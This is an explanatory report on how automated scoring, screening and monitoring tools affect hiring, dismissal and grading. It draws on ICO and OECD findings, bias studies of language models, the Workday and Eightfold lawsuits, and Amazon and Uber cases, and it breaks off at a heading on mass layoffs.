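# Automated decision tools in hiring, firing and student evaluation: how they displace human attention and judgement

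## What the tools do and where people stand in the decision

An automated decision tool is software that turns data about a person into a score, rank, flag or decision, which an organisation then uses to hire, dismiss, grade or discipline that person. Employers use these tools to sort job applications and rate staff. Schools and exam bodies use them to mark work, estimate grades and look for cheating. The organisation usually says there is a human in the loop, meaning that a person can approve or change the tool's output before it takes effect. A reviewer's decision that differs from the output is called an override. Whether a reviewer can override the tool, and for whom, depends largely on what the reviewer sees.

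### One application, from data to consequence

In an invented example, a supermarket chain receives 10,000 applications for 100 places on its graduate scheme. One applicant, a geography graduate who worked three summers on the tills at one of its branches, fills in a form, uploads a CV and plays a 20-minute online game that records her choices and response times. Software combines the game and the CV into a score out of 100, and she gets 58. The chain's recruiters have time to read about 1,000 files, so the company sets the threshold (the score below which an application goes no further) at 63, which 1,000 applicants reach. She falls five points short, mostly because the game lagged on her old phone and poor connection, and she receives a rejection email the next morning.

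Her response time served as a proxy, an easily measured substitute for mental quickness, which the employer cares about but cannot measure directly. People who select by hand also rely on proxies, such as degree class, and response time may work tolerably well across 10,000 applicants while failing for her. The threshold has a different weakness, because it depends on how many applicants the recruiters have time to consider. Nothing about the job makes a 63 suitable and a 62 unsuitable. The branch manager who watched her work for three summers has no part in the process.

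### Three arrangements

If the tool decides alone, the software compares the applicant's score of 58 with the threshold of 63 and sends the rejection email. People chose the game and the threshold, and they can change both for next year's applicants. But they can correct this applicant's result only after she is rejected, and only if she complains. To do that, she must know that a score existed and suspect that it was wrong. She may well not know about the score. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from employers for *Recruitment rewired*, its report on automated hiring. In the *Key findings* chapter, it reported that most of the privacy notices it reviewed were too general to inform candidates properly, although many employers had ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision.

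If the tool filters what a person sees, recruiters read only the 1,000 applications above the line. They can reject a weak candidate whom the software passed, but they can't rescue a good one it stopped, because they never see that application. The company can truthfully say that a recruiter approved everyone it invited to interview, but the software alone rejects the applicant with 58 points, just as it would under full automation.

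The tool may instead advise a recruiter, who opens the whole file and sees the score beside it. He can notice the three summers, call the branch, discount the game and override the score. He can correct scores that are too high or too low, provided he has the time, knowledge and permission. Time is the obvious difficulty, because the company bought the software to avoid reading every file. At ten minutes each, 10,000 applications take almost 1,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

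This pressure can turn an advisory tool into a filter without anyone redesigning the process. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager who could see every candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green score. The manager had been trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrated on the green candidates, might look at some of the amber ones, and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although the manager made each one and had access to all the answers. The tool was therefore advisory for some candidates but in effect made the decision for others.

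Employers often misjudge whether their hiring decisions are automated. According to the *Introduction* to the ICO's report, the regulator contacted 37 employers during 2025 that it thought likely to be using automated recruitment tools. Most thought the legal provisions on automated decisions were unlikely to apply to them, but the ICO concluded that 16 were probably making such decisions. These figures cannot be generalised to all British employers, because the ICO chose firms it already suspected and relied on evidence they gave voluntarily. It did not audit them or examine outcomes for candidates. Still, the findings are good reason to treat an employer's statement that "a person decides" as weak evidence. The ICO also observed that the tension between efficiency and real human involvement was greatest when employers rejected people, which is where a filter's mistakes are hidden.

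The ICO divides tools into those that make a decision and those that support one. California's No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 covers output that serves to "assist or replace" human discretion, the National Law Review reports. Filtering should be a separate category because it looks like support to recruiters but like a decision to applicants.

### Rules, statistical models and language models

How easily a reviewer can spot an error also depends on how the software arrives at its output.

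A fixed rule applies a condition that somebody wrote down. Some employers in the ICO's study began with "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the UK. A "no" ends the application. The ICO does not count this rejection as a "decision" in the legal sense because, in its view, the software enforces a static rule and evaluates nothing. If an applicant ticks the wrong box, anyone who can see the rule and the answer can work out what happened, but somebody still has to check.

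To build a statistical model, developers supply records of past cases and their outcomes, and a fitting procedure finds the weights on each feature that best reproduce those outcomes. The software then applies the weights to new people. Its predictions depend heavily on which outcome the developers chose. The ICO lists tools that predict how likely a candidate is to succeed in the recruiter's selection process. If the training data consist of past selections, the weights reflect earlier recruiters' habits, and the model predicts whom recruiters would pick, which is only a proxy for who would do the job well. A reviewer can check the inputs, such as the CV dates and response times, but can rarely tell from a score of 58 alone which of them mattered.

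A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. It can take an essay or an interview transcript and produce a summary, a mark or a recommendation. *Teaching for today's world*, a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, describes one that Singapore's education ministry uses on its national learning platform. The feature, called the Data Assistant, speeds up the analysis of students' written answers so that teachers can intervene sooner. A teacher using it knows the pupil and can go back to the original answer. Language models can also give fluent reasons for a mark, but those reasons may not reflect how the mark was produced, so a reviewer who has checked the explanation has not necessarily checked the mark.

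A single hiring process can combine all of these, with a right-to-work question at the start, a statistical score in the middle and a machine-written summary for the interviewer.

### Errors, and what a person loses to the tool

A false positive is a person the tool wrongly flagged or selected. A false negative is a person it should have flagged or selected but did not. Which error hurts the individual depends on what the tool looks for. A hiring tool looks for candidates worth interviewing, so the graduate with 58 points is a false negative if she would have done the job well. Cheating-detection software looks for students who cheated, so an innocent student it flags is a false positive.

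Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose that 1,000 of the supermarket's 10,000 applicants would do the job well. With the threshold at 63, 1,000 people pass and 600 of them are good, which leaves 400 false positives and 400 false negatives. If the company lowers the threshold until 2,000 pass, perhaps 800 of the good applicants get through. False negatives fall to 200, false positives rise to 1,200, and the recruiters have twice as many files to read. The company will discover many of its false positives, because recruiters read their files and interview some of them. It will learn almost nothing about its false negatives unless it reads a sample of files from below the threshold.

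An automated tool may displace a person's attention, judgement or authority, and it can displace one without the others. It displaces attention when nobody properly looks at the file, either because a filter withheld it or because of automation complacency, which means checking a system less because it has seemed reliable. It displaces judgement when a recruiter reads an ordinary CV but takes it for a poor one because the system scored it 58. This is automation bias, which means giving a system's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. The tool displaces authority when the recruiter concludes that the candidate deserves an interview but the system accepts nobody below 63, or when head office demands a written defence of every exception. These problems need different remedies. Extra reading time may restore attention, but it does not help recruiters who are not allowed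 to act on what they read.

### How widely organisations use the tools

*How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that automates or supports managerial tasks, a practice researchers call algorithmic management. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

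The OECD attributes those high totals to its broad definition. It counted 15 uses, from allocating shifts and recording working time to sanctioning poor performance, and a firm qualified with any one of them. Hiring was not among the uses, and the tools did not have to involve AI. Tools that evaluate workers are closer to the decisions at issue in dismissal, and their adoption ranged from 90% in the United States to 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, adoption was 14% for tools that sanction poor performance and 23% for tools that reward good performance.

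About 60% of the same managers thought the tools had improved their own decisions, and greater autonomy was among the reasons they gave, which counts against any simple claim that the software takes authority away. But 28% of those using the tools said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision turned out wrong, and 27% said they could not follow the tool's logic. These are all managers' impressions, which cannot show whether the decisions actually got better.

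Workers give lower figures than managers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a survey of workers called AIM-WORK in 2024 and 2025 and published the results in *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025). The survey covered 70,316 people across all EU member states, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, asked workers related questions in 2024, and *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) reports the results for employees.

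| What software does | Joint Research Centre: EU workers, 2024–2025 | Eurofound: EU employees, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sets schedules or working hours | 24% | 10% |
| Allocates tasks | 21% | 18% |
| Monitors | 37% (working hours) | 19% (performance) |

The gap in the first row probably comes from wording. The Joint Research Centre counted people whose rosters or shifts a system allocates automatically. In *A new world of work*, Eurofound counted people for whom a program determines "to a large or some extent" when they have to work. The monitoring figures measure different things, since a clock that logs arrival times is very different from a program that rates performance.

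Other estimates vary even more. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) lists algorithmic management as affecting 42.3% of EU workers in the same 2024 working conditions survey, 51.3% in a Eurobarometer poll, and 14.5% of firms in a survey of enterprises. It points to differences in the surveys' wording and units of analysis. The 42.3% figure probably rests on a wider count than Eurofound's own results. Eurofound's three shares for all workers, not just employees, are 17%, 16% and 10%. These add up to 43%, so they could produce a total of 42.3% only if hardly anyone experienced more than one of the three practices. The Research Service also finds that most current applications assist or augment managers rather than fully automate their decisions. Still, a study by the research agency Visionary Analytics for the European Commission, reported by Desmarais (2025) for Euronews, found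 that a quarter of Europe's workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made.

The figures from the OECD, the Joint Research Centre and Eurofound cover people already in work. The nearest official British statistic for hiring is broader, because it counts AI used for any business purpose. The Office for National Statistics found that 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used some kind of AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. It also cites a survey of senior executives in which 71% of UK firms reported using AI, about twice its own figure, so the choice of respondent alone may change the result considerably. The ICO's evidence indicates that hiring tools are concentrated in jobs that attract many applicants, in graduate and early-career recruitment, and at the early stages before a candidate meets anyone.

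In education, the most useful figures come from TALIS, the OECD's international survey of teachers, which last collected data in 2024. On average, 36% of lower secondary teachers in OECD education systems had used AI (defined to include more than chatbots) in their work. The share was about 75% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates and below 20% in France and Japan. Among the users, 26% had used it to assess or mark student work and 25% to review data on participation or performance. Multiplying the averages suggests that roughly 9% of all these teachers had used AI to assess or mark work. The OECD thinks uptake has probably grown since. Teachers reported only on their own work, so these figures exclude the grading software that exam bodies run, and probably much of the cheating-detection software that schools and universities buy centrally.

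## How software screens job applicants

Hiring software usually handles an application in stages, and each stage passes on less information than it received. In an invented example, a hospital group advertises for payroll managers and 1,000 people apply, of whom 100 would do the job well. The software gives the recruiter a shortlist of 100 people, but only 60 of them are suitable, so it has screened out the other 40 suitable applicants.

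### From résumé to ranked list

Screening starts with parsing, in which software sorts each résumé into fields such as employer, job title, dates and skills. According to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Rejecting Your CV Because of Your Age or Race?*, the system usually then compares this information with the job description and picks out the closest matches. Parsing loses any information that has no field. If an applicant explains that she spent 14 months caring for her father, the fields may show only a gap between jobs. Parsers also make mistakes, for instance when a two-column layout puts one job's dates beside another job's title. Parsing doesn't eliminate anyone, so the recruiter has no reason to look for lost or misread information, which later shows up as a low score.

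Knock-out questions come next. The hospital group asks whether applicants have five years' payroll experience. An applicant who has four years and ten months, and ran a team of 30, has to answer no, and the form has no space to explain. Suppose the questions remove 300 people, eight of them suitable. A recruiter could open those files, but the employer added the questions so that he wouldn't have to.

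The software then scores the remaining 700 against the job description. The simplest method counts how many of the advertised skills appear on the résumé. Eightfold AI, a Californian company whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal, uses a more elaborate method. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, filed against the company on behalf of two job seekers, describes that method in some detail. The complaint is hostile to Eightfold, but it takes its description of the scoring largely from the company's own engineering blog.

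According to that description, a language model first compares the meaning of the résumé with that of the job. It can detect that a machine-learning engineer at a financial technology firm may have much the same abilities as a data scientist at an insurer, which a keyword search would miss. The software then calculates features including the overlap in skills, whether the applicant's past titles lead towards the advertised one, how far her previous employers resemble the new one, and how closely she resembles the hiring manager and high-performing people in the same job. Finally, a model combines these features into a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, using tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs whose outcomes Eightfold knows.

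The complaint quotes Eightfold marketing material that gives interviews, offers and hires as examples of those outcomes. All three record employers' choices rather than anyone's later performance. The comparison with high performers adds some information about performance but also favours people who resemble existing staff. A suitable applicant from an unusual background could therefore score badly even if the software works as intended. Eightfold describes the last step as explainable, but this helps an applicant only if someone opens their file.

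Ranking applicants discards even more information than scoring them. A score of 3.5 might put someone 20th for a job in a small town and 300th for the same job in a capital city. The list also doesn't show how close people are, so the 100th and 101st applicants may be practically tied. The complaint alleges that employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates and often discard the others before anyone looks at them. If so, the point where a recruiter stops reading becomes a cut-off, even if nobody chose it.

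### Rejection and the automated interview

The hospital group keeps only the top 100 applicants. This removes another 600 people, 32 of them suitable, and brings the total number of suitable people removed to 40. The software can send all the rejection emails at once, and a standard email doesn't give the applicant's score, rank or reason for rejection.

Applicants who aren't told whether software rejected them have to guess from details such as the time of the rejection. Derek Mobley, whose lawsuit against the software company Workday is the main American legal test of these tools, began to suspect a machine had rejected him when the email arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. This is weak evidence on its own, because a recruiter could reject people in the afternoon and schedule the emails for the night. A rejection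 within an hour of applying is harder to explain that way, although a simple knock-out rule could produce one without any AI.

Applicants who get through may have to record answers to set questions on camera, with no interviewer present, or answer an AI interviewer's questions. CNews' *Нейросети вносят людей в «черные списки»* (2026), a Russian report based on the Guardian's coverage, cites a World Economic Forum estimate that 90% of employers used some automation in hiring in 2025, from basic filters to AI-run first phone interviews. In a recorded interview, the candidate cannot ask what a vague question means. AI interviewers, which researchers have compared with human ones in field trials, can ask follow-up questions and may recover facts that parsing lost. But a recruiter who reads only the score or summary does not see the candidate's actual answers. If the employer keeps the recording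 and allows time for review, someone can check a rejection against it.

### Why checking the shortlist leaves the false negatives in place

Suppose the hospital group's recruiter reads all 100 shortlisted files and spots all 40 false positives. She still has only 60 of the 100 suitable applicants. Reading the shortlist more carefully can't raise that number, because the 40 false negatives aren't on it.

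The tool looks good to the recruiter because six in ten people on the shortlist were suitable, compared with one in ten of the original applicants. If the employer has ten vacancies, it can fill them all from the shortlist and may lose very little. The harm falls mostly on the 40 suitable applicants left off the shortlist, so the employer has little reason to look for them.

The employer could look for suitable applicants among the 900 it rejected by reading a random sample of their files. About one in 22 of those applicants is suitable, so a sample of 50 would contain about two on average, and there is roughly a 10% chance that it would contain none. The recruiter should read the files without seeing the scores, since experiments on recruiters suggest that a recommendation can sway how they judge a file.

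The problem grows when many employers use the same tool. Suppose a suitable applicant has a 40% chance of wrongly missing any one shortlist. Her chance of missing all ten shortlists at ten employers would be about 1 in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent, but 40% if they shared a tool that made the same mistake about her every time. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University quoted by CNews, compares this to a blacklist and says that a system keeps a record of an earlier rejection and repeats it. But a tool can repeat a rejection without any such record, because the same weights applied to the same résumé will tend to give similar results. It is uncertain how similar they would be. Eightfold says that its score measures how well an applicant matches one particular job, as the employer has set it up, and is not a general grade.

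### Amazon's tool and what it learned

A tool's errors may also affect some groups more than others. The best-known example is an experimental Amazon system that Jeffrey Dastin described for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), citing people familiar with the project. Amazon's engineers began building it in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. They trained its models on résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men.

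By 2015 Amazon had realised that its system did not rate men and women equally for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers neutralised those terms, but they could not be sure that the models would not sort candidates unfairly in other ways. The system also often recommended unqualified people, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at the recommendations without relying on them alone, while Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The episode is good evidence of what a model can learn from past applications, but it doesn't show that Amazon turned anyone down because of the tool.

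### Bias tests on language models

Researchers usually test a language model for bias by giving it the same résumé under different names. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested models that match documents by similarity of meaning, much like the first step in Eightfold's process. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the comparisons between racial groups, and names associated with women in 11% of the comparisons between the sexes. These percentages measure how often a statistically significant preference appeared, not how many people would lose an interview.

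In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had chatbot-type models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences could change the chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

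In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic details to the prompt, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, and found that language models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Interview rates differed by up to 12%. Telling the models not to discriminate, which had worked in simpler tests, did not remove the gap.

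The direction of bias depends on the model, the wording around the résumé and whether the model compares documents or scores them, so a buyer can't assume one direction and correct for it. All three studies tested models that have since been replaced, and did so outside any employer's complete hiring process. They all found that a name alone can change the result, which is a reason to test each tool as its employer has set it up. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools, but most applicants' only recourse is the courts.

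### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in federal court in California in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and that they rejected him every time. He mainly claims disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a legally protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

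Mobley's first difficulty was that Workday was not the employer. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it. On 12 July 2024 she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. She let the disparate impact claims continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The complaint, she wrote in a passage quoted by the law firm Seyfarth, plausibly alleged that customers had "delegated their traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them". She also pointed to the number of rejections and their timing. At this stage of an American lawsuit, the judge assumes the factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so the order is not evidence of how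 the software behaved.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary certification to the age claims, so other applicants over 40 could be told of the case and join it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* notes that four more plaintiffs over 40 said they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview. The legal test was a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Mobley had to allege a common policy, and the judge accepted the use of Workday's recommendation system as one. That July she extended the group to applicants employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had bought.

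In March 2026, Judge Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects applicants, HR Dive reports. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the point, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On 29 May another judge refused the plaintiffs access to Workday's own bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that she found the data privileged because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The ruling denies the plaintiffs some of the most relevant evidence on whether the tools are biased.

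The order of 22 June 2026 dealt mostly with what the plaintiffs could add to their case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Judge Lin allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the screening from its headquarters there. She also let one plaintiff argue that the tools pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck out a new argument that Workday was liable as a direct employer, because the plaintiffs had not had permission to add either.

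The plaintiffs have since asked to represent a much larger class. In support, their experts put the disparity in rejections at more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by lawyers who defend employers. If these calculations are right, chance is not a plausible explanation. But the figures don't show how large the gap is, because the number of standard deviations also depends on the number of applicants. With a million applicants in each of two groups, pass rates of 10% and 9.25% would differ by about 18 standard deviations. With 10,000 in each group, the rates would have to be something like 10% and 3.6% to differ by as much. The figures also can't, by themselves, separate the effect of the software from differences in qualifications or in employers' own choices.

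Workday denies the claims. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring process," a spokesperson told ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, adding that the technology uses only job qualifications and that the company tests it rigorously. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* adds that some customers who hire through Workday don't use its AI tools at all, which is a serious problem for a claim covering all applicants. Customer control is a weaker defence, since customers who use the tools as a filter may never read the lowest-ranked applications. A tool that isn't given applicants' age or health can also still mark them down for an employment gap.

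On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to refuse the larger class and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that the plaintiffs can't show that employers used the tools on them in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). In its filing, Workday describes three separate features, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report. The first compares skills on a résumé with those in the job advertisement, and Workday says most customers have never used it. The second rates how well an application fits the job, and the third searches an employer's past applicants for people who might suit a current vacancy. Judge Lin is due to hear arguments on the class in March 2027.

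By the time of that filing, no court had ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate. Other cases have not resolved the question for hiring software in general. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled the first lawsuit of this kind by a US agency, so no court made a finding. Two later decisions, discussed in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026), show that an employer can win without the court deciding whether it used AI.

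### Applicant scores as consumer reports

The case against Eightfold does not depend on proving discrimination. Erin Kistler, a product manager with about 19 years' experience, and Sruti Bhaumik, a project manager, sued the company in a California state court in January 2026. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) later listed the case as being in federal court. Kistler says she applied for two jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through a web address containing Eightfold's name, and that neither application led to an interview.

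The plaintiffs argue that a Match Score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the law that governs credit bureaux and background checks. If they are right, an employer must tell applicants in a separate document that it will obtain such a report and get their permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a chance to correct mistakes. She could then challenge a false negative that no recruiter would have noticed. She could fix a wrong date or a job that belongs to someone else, but a low score based on accurate data would be much harder to dispute.

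Much of the case depends on whether Eightfold assembles and evaluates information about people for others, as a credit bureau does, or supplies software with which employers do it themselves. The complaint alleges that the company combines applications with data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub and from its own stores. It also alleges, on less certain grounds, that Eightfold gathered Kistler's location and internet activity. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, an opinion article, argues that a company does not become a reporting agency by selling a database in which its customers store personal data. That is true of a plain database, but the argument is weaker if Eightfold uses outside data to produce the score. In 2024 the federal consumer finance regulator issued guidance that supported the plaintiffs' reading, but the Trump administration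 withdrew it in May 2025, according to FindLaw. Eightfold disputes the claims, as Fortune (2026) reported when the suit began, and the case was still pending in August 2026.

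## How monitoring data and ratings lead to dismissal

An employer who rejects an applicant usually knows her only from her application. After a year in a job, an employee has colleagues and supervisors who know a good deal about her that no software records. If monitoring software wrongly marks her as slow or dishonest (a false positive), one of them can often explain what happened, but this helps her only if the explanation reaches someone who can stop the dismissal.

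### From activity data to dismissal

In a hypothetical warehouse, a packer's scanner logs the time of every parcel. Software compares her parcels per hour with a target and counts long gaps between scans as idle time. If she falls short in any week, it issues a warning, and six warnings in a year lead to dismissal. Delivery and taxi platforms follow similar steps, but they often use an anomaly rule, which flags unusual patterns such as a trip far longer than the normal route. Their last step is to block the worker's account.

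One day the packer's scanner breaks and she waits 25 minutes for another. The log shows 25 minutes without a scan, just as it would if she had taken a break. The log has no field for the reason, so it is lost at the first step.

| What happened | What the software records | Who could supply the reason |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner broke | 25 minutes without a scan | The packer, her supervisor, the technician |
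| Police closed a road | A late delivery | The driver, the dispatcher |
| A worker fell ill on shift | Time away from the station | The worker, a first-aider |

Her supervisor can easily supply the missing reason that same day. Three months later, a personnel officer sees only that she has four warnings out of six, and would have to work out what happened on a Tuesday that nobody remembers.

Requiring several warnings protects workers from occasional bad luck. If the packer has a 4% chance of an undeserved warning each week, she has only about a 1.4% chance of collecting six in 50 weeks. But suppose a colleague who works just as hard has an unreliable scanner, which raises his weekly chance to 15%. His chance of collecting six is about 78%. The rule doesn't filter out recurring causes like this, and they produce a long record that looks like good evidence against him.

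### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's lawyer described such a system in a letter to the National Labor Relations Board, a US labour agency, after a worker complained about his dismissal. The lawyer wrote that the system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations regarding quality or productivity without input from supervisors" (Lecher, 2019, *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*). CBS News dates the letter to 4 September 2018 and reports that Amazon had fired about 300 full-time workers, roughly 10% of the workforce, at its Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency in a little over a year.

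Amazon says that supervisors can override the process. This is consistent with the letter if the software starts each warning and a supervisor can then cancel it. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* describes how this worked for "Time off Task", Amazon's term for unexplained absence from a work station. Managers asked workers every day about absences, such as bathroom breaks, and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. According to the letter, the system automatically ended a worker's employment after several warnings. Amazon categorically denied firing people in this way.

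The supervisor's power to override therefore mattered most at the warning stage. How much it protected workers depended on how often supervisors used it, and even a count of overrides would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that most warnings were right or that supervisors rarely had time to listen.

Amazon's disciplinary files show some of the reasons for the warnings. Insurance Journal's *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes a worker in Carteret, New Jersey, who was reprimanded at 2:57 a.m. for being off task for six minutes during that shift. Another worker there got a notice for reaching only 94% of the productivity goal after beating expectations for weeks. Reuters drew on more than 600 notices from 2015 to 2021, some of them positive, and could not tell whether they were representative.

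The total number of notices is better evidence of scale. Amazon issued more than 13,000 "disciplines", which include warnings, suspensions and firings, at its Staten Island warehouse in the year to April 2020, according to Star Vision News, which carried the same investigation. The warehouse had about 5,300 employees. One of them, Bryson, received a notice that he would be fired if he made the same kind of error six times within a year. If each check took ten minutes, checking all 13,000 would take about 2,200 hours, or slightly more than a year's work for one full-time employee, so cost is a weak reason for an employer of that size not to check them.

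Amazon says in its defence that it sets a common standard and warns people before it acts. Rutgers SMLR's *Amazon Fires Employees at Unionized Warehouse as Its Tactics Come Under Scrutiny*, which covers the firing of two workers, quotes the company as saying, "Like any employer, we ask our employees to meet certain minimum expectations." Amazon said that one of the two had received multiple warnings about his performance.

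A packer whose supervisor dislikes her may well be safer if she is judged by a count of parcels rather than by his opinion, and an early warning gives her time to improve. Letting supervisors override the target also allows favouritism, because they can accept a friend's excuse and refuse a stranger's. But a common target treats people consistently only if they work under similar conditions. A packer with a faulty scanner is much more likely to lose his job because he has to meet the same target as everyone else.

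### Amazon Flex and dismissal by email

Contract drivers in Amazon's Flex programme have no shift supervisor nearby. Stephen Normandin, a 63-year-old Army veteran, had delivered parcels around Phoenix for almost four years when an automated email ended his work. Stare Into The Lights My Pretties' *Fired by Bot at Amazon*, a copy of a Bloomberg investigation, reports his explanation that Amazon had sent him to apartment complexes before dawn, when the gates were still locked, and then held the failed deliveries against him. If he is right, the failures had a recurring cause, as with the faulty scanner, and it was Amazon's own scheduling.

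The AI Incident Database describes how software rated Amazon Flex drivers as Fantastic, Great, Fair or At Risk, using data such as when they reached the delivery station and whether they finished the route on time. The software also decided which drivers got more routes and which lost their accounts, and drivers rarely heard from a person. Ars Technica's *Amazon is using algorithms with little human intervention to fire Flex workers* (2021) reports that some drivers blamed bad weather or rejected selfies for the loss of their accounts.

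Bloomberg interviewed former Amazon managers and 15 drivers, four of whom said that Amazon had wrongly dismissed them. These interviews are reasonable evidence of how the programme worked, but they can't show how often it removed good drivers. No court has tested the four drivers' accounts.

The case for automated detection is stronger when the data record the offence itself. For example, some people used bots to grab Flex delivery slots faster than any human could. Amazon Flex (2025) credits a dedicated team, machine-learning detection and tougher login puzzles with cutting the number of slots that bots accepted by more than 98% in a year. This helps honest drivers, and a manager watching by eye could hardly have done it. However, the figure is Amazon's own and doesn't measure how many real drivers the software mistook for bots. The case is also weaker for missed deliveries, because the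 data don't record causes such as a locked gate.

### What counted as review at Uber and Ola

Uber also gave fraud as its reason for closing the accounts of four drivers, who took the company to court. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided their case and two linked ones on 4 April 2023. In the other two, according to TaxiPoint, six Uber drivers and three drivers for its rival Ola Cabs sought access to data about themselves.

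Uber told each of the four that its decision was final, and gave three of them no details of what they had supposedly done. It denied that software had made the decision. Uber said that a program called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that employees on a specialist risk team then investigated. Its internal protocols required these employees to consider facts beyond the software's output, and two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the lower court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention" in March 2021.

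In theory this is a fairly demanding form of human review, but the Court of Appeal examined what had happened to these particular drivers. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, the court found that Uber had not explained how the employees had influenced the decisions. It also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. It held that Uber had decided those three cases by software alone, in breach of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In the judgment's words, quoted by Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers, the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

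The remaining driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview with that driver before closing the account, which persuaded the court that a person had probably intervened. An interview gives a driver the chance to mention a closed road or a faulty location signal, but it doesn't guarantee that the interviewer weighs the answer fairly. Uber's staff may also have looked carefully at the other three cases and kept no useful record. The court ruled on how Uber had reached its decisions, not on whether the drivers had cheated.

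Uber also refused to explain its software's logic, because fraudsters could use the explanation to avoid detection and competitors could copy the methods. A driver who knows the exact rule can indeed stay just inside it, but the court held that trade secrets could not justify withholding everything. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary on the three rulings, explains that companies must disclose the factors in a decision and their relative weight in general terms. Ola's drivers had asked about a fraud probability score, an earnings profile and the allocation of rides, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. In their case the court wanted information complete enough for a driver to understand why a decision was made.

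The court limited the right to an explanation to decisions made by software alone. Metikoš objects that a score can play a crucial part even when a person formally decides, and that the worker then has no such right. An employer with a convincing human reviewer may owe the worker less information than an employer without one.

The dispute continued after the rulings. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* attributes a much larger penalty to the Dutch data protection authority, but a vendor's blog is weak evidence for so large a figure. Legislators have meanwhile addressed automated management directly in the EU's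 Platform Work Directive and California's SB 947.

### Choosing people for mass layoffs

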